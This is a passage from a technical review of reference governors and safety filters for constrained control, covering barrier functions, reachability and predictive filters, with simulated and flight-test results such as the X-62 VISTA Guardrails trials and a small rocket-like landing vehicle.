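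Kolmanovsky and Li simulated many combinations of starting state and constant command for 30 seconds each. They counted a combination as safe if $x_1$ never exceeded 3.5 and ended within 0.01 of the command. They then fitted four simple regions well inside the set of safe points. Ten times a second, the governor checked whether the state and a candidate command lay in one of these regions, so it didn't need to run simulations during operation. With this governor, the system followed the command profile without diverging, and $x_1$ stayed below 3.5. Because the regions are based on a finite sample of simulations, an unsafe combination could in principle lie between the sampled points. Other designers train a classifier on such samples.

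Disturbances make simulation require much more computation, because the governor or its designer must consider many possible disturbance sequences for each command. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* spreads this work across parallel processors.

### Energy as a safety test

A Lyapunov function, *V*(*x*, *v*), can replace the simulation. It behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It is zero when the system is at rest at the command *v*, positive elsewhere, and never increases while the command stays constant. The states with *V* below a given level therefore form an invariant set. If Γ(*v*) is a level low enough that this whole set respects the limits, the governor only has to check that

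$$V(x,v) \le \Gamma(v).$$

Consider a cart whose controller pulls it towards the command like a damped spring, with a wall at position 5. With unit mass and stiffness, its energy at position *p* and speed *s* is

$$V = \tfrac12 (p-v)^2 + \tfrac12 s^2.$$

The cart needs an energy of at least Γ(*v*) = ½(5 − *v*)² to reach the wall. If it is at rest at position 1, the test accepts commands up to 3, because a cart with no friction would swing from 1 to 5 around a command of 3. A real cart loses energy and would overshoot less, so a simulation would allow a larger command. Lyapunov tests are usually conservative for this reason, but they need no prediction and do not depend on the exact amount of damping.

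Garone and Nicotra (2014), in *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints*, gave a formula for Γ that covers a large class of systems. If the Lyapunov function is $(x-\bar x_v)^{\top}P(x-\bar x_v)$ and the limit is $c^{\top}x \le d$, the largest safe level is

$$\Gamma(v) = \frac{(d - c^{\top}\bar x_v)^2}{c^{\top}P^{-1}c}.$$

After a change of coordinates, the sets of equal energy become spheres, and Γ is the squared distance from their centre to the limit. With several limits, the governor uses the smallest Γ.

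They also removed the search for a command. Their explicit reference governor moves the command continuously towards the request, at a speed that depends on the remaining room:

$$\dot v = k\,[\Gamma(v) - V(x,v)]\,\frac{r-v}{\max(|r-v|,\delta)}.$$

Here *k* is a positive constant that can be very large, and δ is a small number that makes the command stop smoothly at the request. An additional factor stops the command just inside the limits if the request is unsafe.

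The safety proof relies on *V* and Γ changing continuously, which means *V* cannot exceed Γ without first equalling it. When the two are equal, the formula holds the command constant. Γ then stays constant and *V* cannot increase, so *V* never exceeds Γ. This holds for any request signal, even one that jumps. If the request is constant and safe, the applied command converges to it, although the theorem does not guarantee that it gets there in finite time.

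The explicit governor suits small computers and very fast systems, but it usually responds more slowly than governors that predict and optimize. Garone and Nicotra regard calculating Γ as the main difficulty for systems that the formula does not cover. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) also controls the command's rate of change but derives its rule from barrier functions. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the idea of remaining room to disturbed systems by measuring how far a system would stay from its limits under the worst disturbances if the command remained constant.

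### Measuring the distance from a linear model

It is also possible to keep the convenient linear prediction and calculate how wrong it could be. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *A Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Disturbance Inputs*, do this with the logarithmic norm of a matrix *F*:

$$\mu(F) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hF\| - 1}{h}.$$

Unlike an ordinary norm, the logarithmic norm can be negative. When applied to the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve, it bounds how fast two nearby trajectories can separate. If it is at most −*m* everywhere in the operating range, with *m* positive, the trajectories converge at a rate of at least *m*.

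Let *e* be the difference between the real response and the linear prediction. It grows because the system's true slopes differ from those of the linear model, and it shrinks because trajectories converge:

$$\frac{d\|e\|}{dt} \le -m\|e\| + \eta_x\|\delta x\| + \eta_v\|\delta v\|.$$

Here δ*x* is the predicted deviation from the current resting state, δ*v* is the change in the command, and the constants $\eta_x$ and $\eta_v$ measure how much the slopes vary. The error is therefore at most a multiple of the command change plus a multiple of the largest disturbance, and the governor tightens its limits by that amount. A small command change needs only a small margin, whereas using a single margin for the whole operating range can slow the governor or keep the command from ever reaching a safe request.

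Three governors were compared on a simulated system with two state variables. The governor that relied on the linear model broke a limit even without disturbances, and with them it reached a point where it could find no solution. The governor with the logarithmic-norm margin and another that simulated the nonlinear system both kept the limits. The simulating governor responded faster but took an average of 172.7 milliseconds per update, against 5.5 for the governor with the margin. Updates were due every 50 milliseconds, so the simulating governor was too slow for real-time use in that implementation, though better code would speed up both.

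The method requires trajectories to converge throughout the operating range. The runaway system would fail this requirement because nearby trajectories move apart when its actuator is at its limit and $x_1$ is positive.

### Noise without a bound

Engineers often describe wind and turbulence with a normal distribution, which gives every disturbance, however large, some probability. No margin can then guarantee a limit absolutely. A chance constraint asks instead that the output respect the limit with at least a chosen probability β at each moment. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, the output is also normally distributed, and the requirement that *y* stay below *g* with probability β becomes

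$$\hat y(j) \le g - z_\beta\,\sigma_j.$$

Here $\hat y(j)$ is the average predicted output, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation, and $z_\beta$ is about 2.33 for 99 percent and 3.09 for 99.9 percent. If the limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 2, the governor keeps the average below 95.3 for 99 percent or 93.8 for 99.9 percent. The standard deviation does not depend on the command, so the designer can calculate the margin in advance.

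When there are several limits, the designer can divide the permitted risk among them. If two limits each hold with 99 percent probability, both hold together with at least 98 percent probability. In *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor*, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2020) developed a governor of this kind and demonstrated it on simulated aircraft. It can also reset the controller's internal memory, such as its running sum of past errors, which lets the system recover from more starting states.

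However, recursive feasibility is lost, because after a command passes the test, an exceptionally strong gust can move the system to a state where no command passes, including the last one. The governor then holds the last command, because the calculation that approved it already allowed for future gusts at every later step, including rare ones. Kolmanovsky and Li report a proof that, with this rule and a safe start, the output still stays within its limits with probability β at every moment, and that a suitable constant request eventually takes full effect with probability one.

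A 99 percent guarantee gives the probability of safety before the gusts are known, so an aircraft that has just met an exceptional gust may have a lower chance of staying safe. The guarantee also applies to each moment separately. At one update per second, it permits an average of up to 36 violations an hour, so a designer who wants a whole flight to be safe has to choose β much closer to 1.

### When the bound is wrong

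All these guarantees depend on assumed bounds that someone has to supply. If the slider's position estimate can be wrong by 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the true push can reach 1.1, which breaks the limit, while the governor calculates 0.9 and does not intervene. If a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound, even the last command may fail the test at the next state. The governor can still hold that command, but the proof that this is safe no longer applies.

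Probabilistic margins can fail in the same way, because the chance-constrained governors above assume that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. For the slider, independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.05 give the position a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the same random disturbance persisted from step to step, as a steady wind might, the position's standard deviation would be 0.1, and a margin based on independence would be far too small.

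A designer can assume a generous bound on the disturbance, but this can make the governor so cautious that it follows few commands. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a less cautious governor for disturbances that are large but change slowly. An observer estimates the disturbance, the controller cancels the estimated disturbance, and the governor has to allow only for the estimation error. Because that error changes as the observer settles, the governor uses a sequence of admissible sets, which a designer can calculate and store beforehand.

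A test of the new governor used a simulated transport aircraft whose angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, had to stay within 2 degrees. The disturbance to the elevator, the surface that pitches the aircraft, could reach 26 degrees but change by only about 1 degree per second. Without a governor, the aircraft exceeded its limits. A conventional robust governor and the new one both kept the aircraft within them, but the new one followed the request faster and used more of the permitted range.

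Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties*, combined a governor with an adaptive controller, which continually estimates and cancels the difference between the aircraft and its model. On a simulated F-16, a governor that did not account for this difference let the angle of attack and a wing flap exceed their limits. A robust governor kept the limits but followed the pilot's request with large errors. The adaptive combination kept the limits and followed the request most closely. To leave a safety margin, it tightened the 4-degree limit on angle of attack by less than 0.04 degrees, but the elevator's 25-degree limit by over 4 degrees, because cancelling a disturbance uses up part of an actuator's range.

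The proof did not fully cover that simulation, because Zhao and colleagues calculated the margins for an estimator that updates every hundredth of a millisecond but simulated one that updates every millisecond. The margins still held, and in their experience such calculations are stricter than necessary. Both of these designs also change the controller, whereas an ordinary governor leaves it unchanged.

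*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that when the model is corrected during operation, the last command may be unsafe according to the new model even though it was safe according to the old one. A scalar governor can only choose commands on the line between the last command and the request, and the only safe commands may then lie off that line. The paper therefore develops a governor that can choose commands off the line.

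## What changes if the filter acts on actions instead of commands?

An action filter changes what the controller sends to the machine, so unlike a governor, it does not depend on that controller. It can produce movements that the controller never would, but it interrupts the feedback between controller and machine whenever it intervenes.

An action filter also cannot rely on the governor's usual fallback of repeating the last command, because repeating the last action may be unsafe. For example, a car that keeps its throttle setting may run into a wall. The designer needs another way to ensure that a safe action will still exist a moment later, and the main methods differ in how they do this.

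### Barrier functions

A barrier function, *h*(*x*), measures the room that remains before the state reaches the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. By a theorem from 1942, known as Nagumo's theorem, the state stays inside exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the edge. A filter based on that theorem alone could let a machine run at full speed to the edge and then turn it back abruptly. The barrier condition also limits how fast the machine may approach:

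$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of *h*, which depends on the action *u*, and α is a positive constant. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose a robot at distance *d* from a wall must stay at least 1 metre away, and its action is its approach speed. The barrier function is *h* = *d* − 1. With α = 0.5 per second, the approach speed may be at most 0.5(*d* − 1). A request for 3 m/s passes unchanged if the robot is at least 7 metres away. At 5 metres the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, and at 3 metres to 1 m/s. If the request stays at 3 m/s, a robot that starts 5 metres away is 2.47 metres from the wall after two seconds and 1.03 metres after ten. A request to back away always passes unchanged.

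With several actions at once, the filter chooses the combination closest to the request:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\rm req}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

This form assumes that the machine's motion is $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, which may be nonlinear in the state but is linear in the action. The problem is then a small quadratic program. With one barrier and no actuator limits, the solution is a formula:

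$$u = u_{\rm req} + \frac{\max\{0,\ -\alpha h - \nabla h^{\top} f - a^{\top}u_{\rm req}\}}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a = g(x)^{\top}\nabla h(x).$$

The numerator is the amount by which the request falls short of the condition. The filter adds just enough in the direction *a*, which increases *h* fastest, to make up the shortfall.

The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) calls this an open research question, especially when actuators have limits. Designers often use a simplified model of the machine, as the wall example does by assuming that the robot can change its speed instantly. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives conditions under which such a simplification is sound. The designer has to satisfy the barrier condition with a margin η, and the parts left out of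 the model, such as the motors, have to settle quickly enough. With a margin of 0.1 m/s, the robot's speed limit at 5 metres would drop from 2 m/s to 1.9 m/s.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Now suppose that the robot's action is its acceleration and that its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Its state is its distance *d* and its approach speed *s*. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, calculates how close to the limit the machine would come if it did everything possible to stay away:

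$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(x(t)).$$

This is the value function. If *V* is negative, no sequence of actions can save the machine. The states where *V* is zero or more form the largest possible invariant set, so no other filter can safely allow more states. For the approaching robot, the best available response is full braking, which gives

$$V(d,s) = d - 1 - \tfrac12 s^2.$$

At 7 metres and 3 m/s, *V* is 1.5, because full braking would stop the robot 1.5 metres short of its limit.

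The filter passes every request while *V* is positive. When *V* reaches zero, it applies the action that makes *V* as large as possible. It is called least restrictive because it intervenes only when that is necessary for safety. A robot that keeps requesting 3 m/s travels at full speed until it is 5.5 metres from the wall, then brakes as hard as it can and stops exactly 1 metre away.

The filter can switch rapidly between the requested action and the safe action, which engineers call chattering. Designers can reduce it by holding the safe action for a short time or by blending the two actions near the edge. They can also have the filter intervene while *V* is still slightly positive, to allow for numerical errors.

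Few machines have a value function that can be written as a short formula. The usual method is to calculate *V* on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Wabersich and colleagues solved a two-variable problem on a 101-by-201 grid in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. For larger systems, researchers split the state into parts or approximate *V* with neural networks.

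### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the safe set in advance. It accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere known to be safe. If it can't, it looks for the closest action that does have such a plan:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\rm req}-u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\ \ x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\ \ x_i \in X,\ \ u_i \in U,\ \ x_N \in S_f.$$

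*X* and *U* are the permitted states and actions, *N* is the number of steps in the plan, and $S_f$ is a small set of states in which the machine can remain indefinitely, such as standing still away from the wall. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only the first action of each plan and then plans again, so the machine may never carry out the rest of any plan.

Suppose the filter updates once a second. The robot is 6 metres from the wall, moving at 3 m/s, and the requested action is to hold that speed. After another second it would be 3 metres away and need 4.5 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the request. The smallest sufficient change is to brake at about 0.81 m/s² for that second. The robot is then 3.40 metres away and moving at 2.19 m/s, and full braking would stop it exactly 1 metre from the wall.

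If the model is accurate, a filter that has found one plan can always find another. After the machine takes the first step, the remaining steps still lead to $S_f$, and adding one step that stays inside $S_f$ completes a new plan. The filter therefore has recursive feasibility, just as a governor does because it can repeat its last command.

A longer plan gives the robot more freedom but takes more computation. If plans could last only two seconds and had to end at a standstill, the robot could never exceed 2 m/s, even far from the wall. The filter also has to solve its optimization problem reliably in real time, which Wabersich and colleagues call the central challenge of this method.

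### Backup manoeuvres and blending

The backup-set method replaces the search for a plan with a single manoeuvre that the designer chooses beforehand. At each update, the filter simulates that manoeuvre from the present state for a time *T* and records the smallest margin:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Bigl\{\,h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state that the manoeuvre reaches after time θ, and $h_b$ is positive inside a small backup set where the manoeuvre can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If $h_I$ is positive, the machine can carry out the manoeuvre without breaking a limit and will finish in the backup set. The states where $h_I$ is zero or more form an invariant set that is usually much larger than the backup set. Its size depends on how good the manoeuvre is. Full braking is the robot's best response,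 so a long enough simulation of it allows almost everything that the value function allows.

A conventional barrier filter would also need the slope of $h_I$, which means calculating how a small change in each state variable affects the whole simulated trajectory. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this calculation by blending the requested action with the backup action:

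$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\rm req} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The positive constant β determines how close to the edge the machine gets before the backup action dominates. If the robot is travelling at 3 m/s and the requested acceleration is zero, then with β = 1 the filter brakes at 0.22 m/s² when the robot is 7 metres from the wall, at 0.61 m/s² at 6 metres, and at the full 1 m/s² at 5.5 metres.

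Blending uses only the value of $h_I$, so it also works when a designer combines several limits by taking the smallest margin. It also keeps actions within actuator limits when each actuator has a minimum and a maximum, because any mixture of two permitted actions is then permitted. Singletary and colleagues flew a version on a modified F-16 in which the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which avoids crossing both a map boundary and altitude limits.

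However, λ depends on the state and not on the request, so the formula weakens safe requests as well as unsafe ones. At the edge, it replaces every request with the backup action. If that action were just to stand still, a robot that reached the edge could never leave. An earlier version for small drones had a backup manoeuvre that moved the drone some distance back from the boundary before stopping it.

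### The action governor

The action governor applies the governor's idea of an admissible set to actions. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simple stabilizing controller and a set Π of pairs, each made up of a state and a constant command. Starting from any pair in Π, that controller would keep within every limit under any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

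The action itself can come from any other controller, including one that is still learning. At each step, the governor considers the actions that break no limit now and that lead, under every possible disturbance, to a state with at least one command in Π. It applies the one closest to the request:

$$u(t) = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\rm req}(t)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x(t),u)\in C,\ \ f(x(t),u,w)\in \mathrm{proj}_x\,\Pi\ \ \text{for all } w \in W.$$

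*C* contains the permitted combinations of state and action, and $\mathrm{proj}_x\,\Pi$ contains the states that appear in Π. If no action qualifies, the simple controller takes over with a command from Π.

Π only has to be returnable, not invariant. The system may leave Π for a while under a constant command, provided that it breaks no limit in the meantime and eventually comes back. Consider a child's swing with a height limit. A designer could certify only the states near the lowest point, at speeds too low to carry the swing over the limit. The swing leaves this set on every pass and comes back half a swing later. While the system is outside Π, the governor can keep the simple controller running with its last certified command. The pendulum governor with a shortened list of inequalities could repeat its last command for the same reason.

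Returnability makes Π easier to find and reduces the memory needed to store it. For a system with finitely many states and commands, Fang and colleagues start from resting states known to be safe. They then repeatedly add any pair that breaks no limit and can lead only to successors already certified. The designer can later discard any of the added pairs to save memory, and the rest are still safe and returnable. For a linear system, Π can be the same admissible set that a reference governor uses. That set is invariant, so once an acceptable action exists, one always will, and the simple controller never has to take over.

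### Comparing the filters

| Method | What must be known | Computed in advance | Computed while running | Bypasses the controller? | How abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command governor | Model of machine and controller together | Admissible set | A formula, a search or a small optimization | No | Gradual, because the controller carries out the changed command |
| Barrier filter | Model of the machine and a valid barrier function | The barrier function | Small quadratic program | Yes, as far as the condition requires | Gradual, starting before the edge |
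| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | Model of the machine and its actuator limits | Value function for all states | Looking up the value and the best action | Yes, completely at the edge | Sudden, unless blended |
| Predictive filter | Model of the machine and a safe final set | The final set | A plan many steps long | Yes, as far as a new plan requires | Usually mild with a long plan |
| Backup filter with blending | Model, backup manoeuvre and backup set | The backup set | One simulation of the manoeuvre | Yes, in proportion to λ | Gradual |
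| Action governor | Model, disturbance bounds and a simple stabilizing controller | The set Π | Small optimization or search | Yes, when the request would leave the safe states | Can be sudden at the edge |

Wabersich and colleagues compared several of these methods on a simulated inverted pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright. Its motor was too weak to hold it still beyond about 0.15 radians, so at larger angles the pendulum was safe only if it was already swinging back. For six seconds the requests alternated between full torque in one direction and the other, a pattern meant to break the limits.

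Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but they differed in how much they interfered. The simplest filter switched to a fixed safe controller at the edge of a small safe set, and its action chattered. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter had a much larger safe set and intervened less. The barrier filter removed the chattering, but its safe set was smaller than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter's. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead changed the requests least in total but needed several orders of magnitude more computation. When it planned only two steps ahead, it changed the requests more than any other filter did.

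They also calculated what an ideal filter would have done if it had known every future request. It overrode the requests for the first 1.8 seconds, which put the pendulum in a position where it could follow all the remaining requests unchanged. The ideal filter did far better than any real filter, and the real filters differed little by comparison. Much of the conservatism of action filters therefore comes from not knowing what the operator will request next. If a designer knows the coming requests, a predictive filter can include them in its optimization.

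Barrier filters are conservative in another way, because they can reject harmless actions. The robot 5 metres from the wall could safely travel at 3 m/s for half a second and then slow down, but the filter allows only 2 m/s. Raising α to 1 would raise the limit to 4 m/s, but the robot would then have to brake twice as hard at any given speed as it approached the wall.

### When no action is allowed

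A barrier filter fails if no available action satisfies its condition. Suppose a designer keeps the rule that speed may be at most 0.5(*d* − 1) for the robot whose brakes deliver only 1 m/s². When the robot is moving at the maximum allowed speed, it has to slow down at a rate of half its speed to keep following the rule. At 7 metres and 3 m/s this takes 1.5 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. The robot is still safe, because full braking would stop it 2.5 metres from the wall.

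Farther away, the same rule allows dangerous speeds. At 13 metres it allows 6 m/s, but the robot needs 18 metres to stop from that speed. The remedy is a barrier function that accounts for the robot's braking limits, such as the value function or the margin from a simulated backup manoeuvre.

Another remedy is to soften the condition with a slack variable ξ, which measures how far the filter may violate it:

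$$\min_{u,\ \xi \ge 0}\ \|u-u_{\rm req}\|^2 + p\,\xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x) - \xi.$$

With a large penalty *p*, the filter uses little slack unless more is needed. The robot at 7 metres would brake almost as hard as it could and stop safely. The robot at 13 metres and 6 m/s would also brake but would still hit the wall. *Power System CBFs* (2026) applies this kind of filter to electricity networks and guarantees the original limit only when the slack is zero. Predictive filters can also use slack after a disturbance leaves them without a plan, but Wabersich and colleagues warn that the slack may never return to zero.

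Sometimes the limits themselves are incompatible. Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026), in *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, give the example of an unstable system,

$$\dot x = ax + u, \qquad |x| \le x_{\max},\quad |u| \le u_{\max},\quad a > 0.$$

If *a* and $u_{\max}$ are both 1 and $x_{\max}$ is 2, then a state of 1.5 respects the limit. But even under full opposing action, the state grows by at least 0.5 per unit of time, and faster as it gets larger, so no filter or controller can keep it below 2. The designer has to start the system in a smaller set of states, install a stronger actuator or accept a different limit.

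### Getting stuck

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, and its controller always outputs a movement straight towards the goal. At the pillar, the barrier filter removes the part of that movement that points into the pillar. If the robot, pillar and goal are exactly in line, no movement remains, so the robot stops and stays there because the controller keeps outputting the same movement.

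Depending on the controller, a robot slightly off that line may slide around the pillar, or the controller and filter together may pull it back to the same resting point. If they pull it back, a whole region of starting positions leads to a permanent halt. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that recent analyses have found unwanted resting points of both kinds.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulated both cases with a circular obstacle. With the initial controller, some trajectories ended at a point on the obstacle's edge. Training the controller with the filter in place removed this trap, and every simulated trajectory then reached the goal. One resting point probably remained, but the robot would stop there only if it arrived along an exact path. This is the best possible outcome for a linear controller with a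 filter around such an obstacle, because no choice of controller can remove the last resting point.

In simpler cases, a designer can check for traps in advance. For a stable linear system with one linear limit, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the unwanted resting point and shows that, apart from a borderline case, there is at most one. A predictive filter can also get stuck, because its plans must end somewhere safe but need not reach the goal. The general remedy is to change the requests, either by retraining the controller or by having a planner route around the obstacle.

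### Governors that use barrier functions

Some recent governors apply barrier functions to the command instead of the action. This can also solve the problem of infeasibility. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* treats the command's rate of change as if it were an action. It combines all the limits into one smooth function *H*(*x*, *v*), using energy margins like those of the explicit reference governor, and solves

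$$\min_{\dot v}\ \|\dot v - \dot v_{\rm req}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot H \ge -\alpha H,$$

where $\dot v_{\rm req}$ points from the applied command towards the request. This problem has a closed-form solution like the one for a single barrier. From a safe start it is also always feasible, because holding the command constant keeps *H* from decreasing.

The paper proves that the command reaches a constant request if the request lies strictly inside a convex set of safe commands. In a simulation, a two-jointed robot arm reached its target from all 20 starting positions tested without any part of it touching a circular obstacle. The obstacle makes the set of safe commands non-convex, so the proof does not cover this case, and the arm might get stuck from other starting positions.

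Yoon and colleagues' governor chooses a new command at every moment, subject to barrier conditions on both the outputs and the controller's actions. Those conditions may exclude the last command, so there may be no command the governor can choose. For linear systems whose controllers add up past errors, they derive an exact test of whether the governor always has a solution. It has none when some combination of its conditions is contradictory, for example when one requires a command of at least 3 and another a command of at most 2. Only a finite number of combinations need checking, nine for a system with one command and at most 46 for a system with two. For each combination, the designer finds the state in the operating set that comes closest to a contradiction. If none of these states produces a contradiction, the governor will always have a solution and will keep every limit.

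If the test fails, the designer can adjust the governor's constants and, if that is not enough, relax the limit on the actions. Yoon and colleagues prove that a sufficient relaxation always exists, but it can be large. In one example from the second part of the work (Yoon, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the controller's permitted action had to grow by a factor of 5.84. Relaxing the limit helps only if the actuator can deliver the larger action, so the method is most useful where the original limit was set cautiously below the physical maximum.

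Their aircraft simulations show how little room the limits can leave. In a model of the X-29A, an experimental aircraft that is unstable without its controller, the pitch rate had to stay within 16 degrees per second and the elevator within 6 degrees. Holding the maximum pitch rate takes 5.967 degrees of elevator. The governor kept both limits, but with a slightly tighter elevator limit it would have lost feasibility and the aircraft would have broken its limits. In a model of the F-4 fighter, the pilot requested a roll rate of 15 degrees per second and a sideways load of 0.0312 g, but at that roll rate the limits allowed a steady sideways load of at most 0.0178 g. The governor followed the roll request closely and reduced the sideways load.

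## How have governors performed on real machines and with human operators?

Most of the results described so far come from simulations. A simulation can leave out problems that occur on real machines, such as an actuator that responds differently from its model or a pilot who resists the governor.

### A pilot trying to break the limits

An early version of the Guardrails filter stopped a small drone flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a boundary. In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a later version on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary and colleagues report 14 test points over five flights, and a human pilot flew the aircraft in all of them. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that its AI agents had flown the X-62 in a separate series of tests.

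Guardrails adjusted the pilot's requests for roll rate and load factor (the force on the pilot in g, or multiples of normal weight), then passed them to the aircraft's existing flight controls, which moved the control surfaces. It therefore intervened at the same stage as a governor, although its method of blending the pilot's request with a backup turn comes from action filters. Its deliberately simple model treated the aircraft as a point mass, ignored wind, and assumed that the nose always pointed along the direction of flight.

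The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to descend through the floor. Both limits held. The pilot kept at least partial control throughout and regained full control quickly after turning away from the ceiling.

The filter performed less well near the floor. It began to intervene while the aircraft was relatively far above the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control switched rapidly between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A filter that took over more firmly would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more control near the floor.

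The load limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the filter clamped the command and not the response. In the filter's model, the load *n* follows the command *c* according to

$$\dot n = \frac{c-n}{\tau},$$

where τ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. Under this equation the load approaches the command but never passes it, so a command of at most 4 g would be enough to keep the load within 4 g. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and swings slightly past the command, which is the usual problem with clipping. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping the command at a lower value, which would add a margin, or limiting the load itself with the help of a better actuator model.

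Other tests added a boundary on the map. The pilot flew straight at it, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but the filter, now almost fully in control, kept the aircraft on course. In one test that combined the boundary, the floor and the load limits, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break them. The aircraft stayed within the boundary and above the floor, but again slightly exceeded the load limits. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control speed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

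They count all 14 test points as successes, including those in which the load overshot. Fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they had been a random sample of difficult flights, a filter that failed in one such flight out of six would have had about an 8 percent chance of passing all 14. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so independent replication would be valuable.

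### Fuel cells and car engines

Governors in the strict sense have run on much smaller computers. A vehicle's fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, and a sudden demand for power can use up oxygen faster than the compressor supplies it. The compressor also has airflow and voltage limits. Garone and colleagues report that one fuel-cell governor ran on a production microcontroller, a small computer of the kind built into vehicles. Each update took 1.3 milliseconds, with one due every 10 milliseconds, and the governor occupied 4 kilobytes of read-only memory.

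Garone and colleagues cite the same project as an example of dropping nearly redundant inequalities, as was done for the pendulum, which can cut computation by a factor of ten with some loss of performance. The governor used a linear model and corrected for the fuel cell's nonlinear behaviour using the constant-error assumption described earlier, so it had no guarantee of recursive feasibility. The time and memory figures show that a governor can run on cheap hardware, but they do not measure how well it protected the fuel cell.

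Turbocharged petrol engines have a similar problem with their compressors. Manufacturers make these engines small to save fuel, which leaves a smaller margin before the compressor surges. Researchers have used a vehicle to test governors that limit the engine's air-charge command, but Garone and colleagues give no figures for how well the governors worked.

A governor can also adjust the signals that a controller sends to the actuators, which lets engineers retune the controller without redesigning the governor. However, this puts the governor inside the feedback loop, where Garone and colleagues considered its properties largely unstudied. A human operator can create a similar loop by changing the request in response to conditions. The standard theory does not model the operator because it treats requests as given.

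### Landing with and without a governor

In *Safe Autonomous Landing of Rocket-Like Vehicles*, Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) flew the same vehicle with and without a governor. The vehicle, a rocket-like cylinder joined to a small drone that supplied the thrust, weighed 1.64 kilograms. It flew indoors, where cameras measured its position 100 times a second.

The vehicle had to stay inside a cone that opened upwards from the landing site, so the lower it flew, the closer it had to be to the site. Its controller followed a target that moved down a fixed vertical path. The governor changed only how fast the target moved, much like the governor for the precision manufacturing machine described earlier. In one scenario the vehicle was descending steadily when the landing controller took over, and in the other it was falling faster, to imitate the end of an unpowered descent.

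| | Steady descent, no governor | Steady descent, governor | Fast descent, no governor | Fast descent, governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance inside the cone (m) | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Final horizontal error (m) | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Final height above the site (m) | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Final speed (m/s) | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Time (s) | 2.71 | 8.48 | 2.06 | 5.80 |

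The steady descent began about 1.6 metres to one side of the path. Without the governor, the vehicle had no time to correct this and left the cone, which is why its smallest distance is negative. The governor slowed the target almost to a stop while the vehicle slid down the inside edge of the cone. In the fast descent, the ungoverned vehicle stayed inside the cone, but its target reached the end of the path while the vehicle was still almost a metre up, so switching off the motors then would have dropped it. The governor slowed the target and briefly moved it back up the path.

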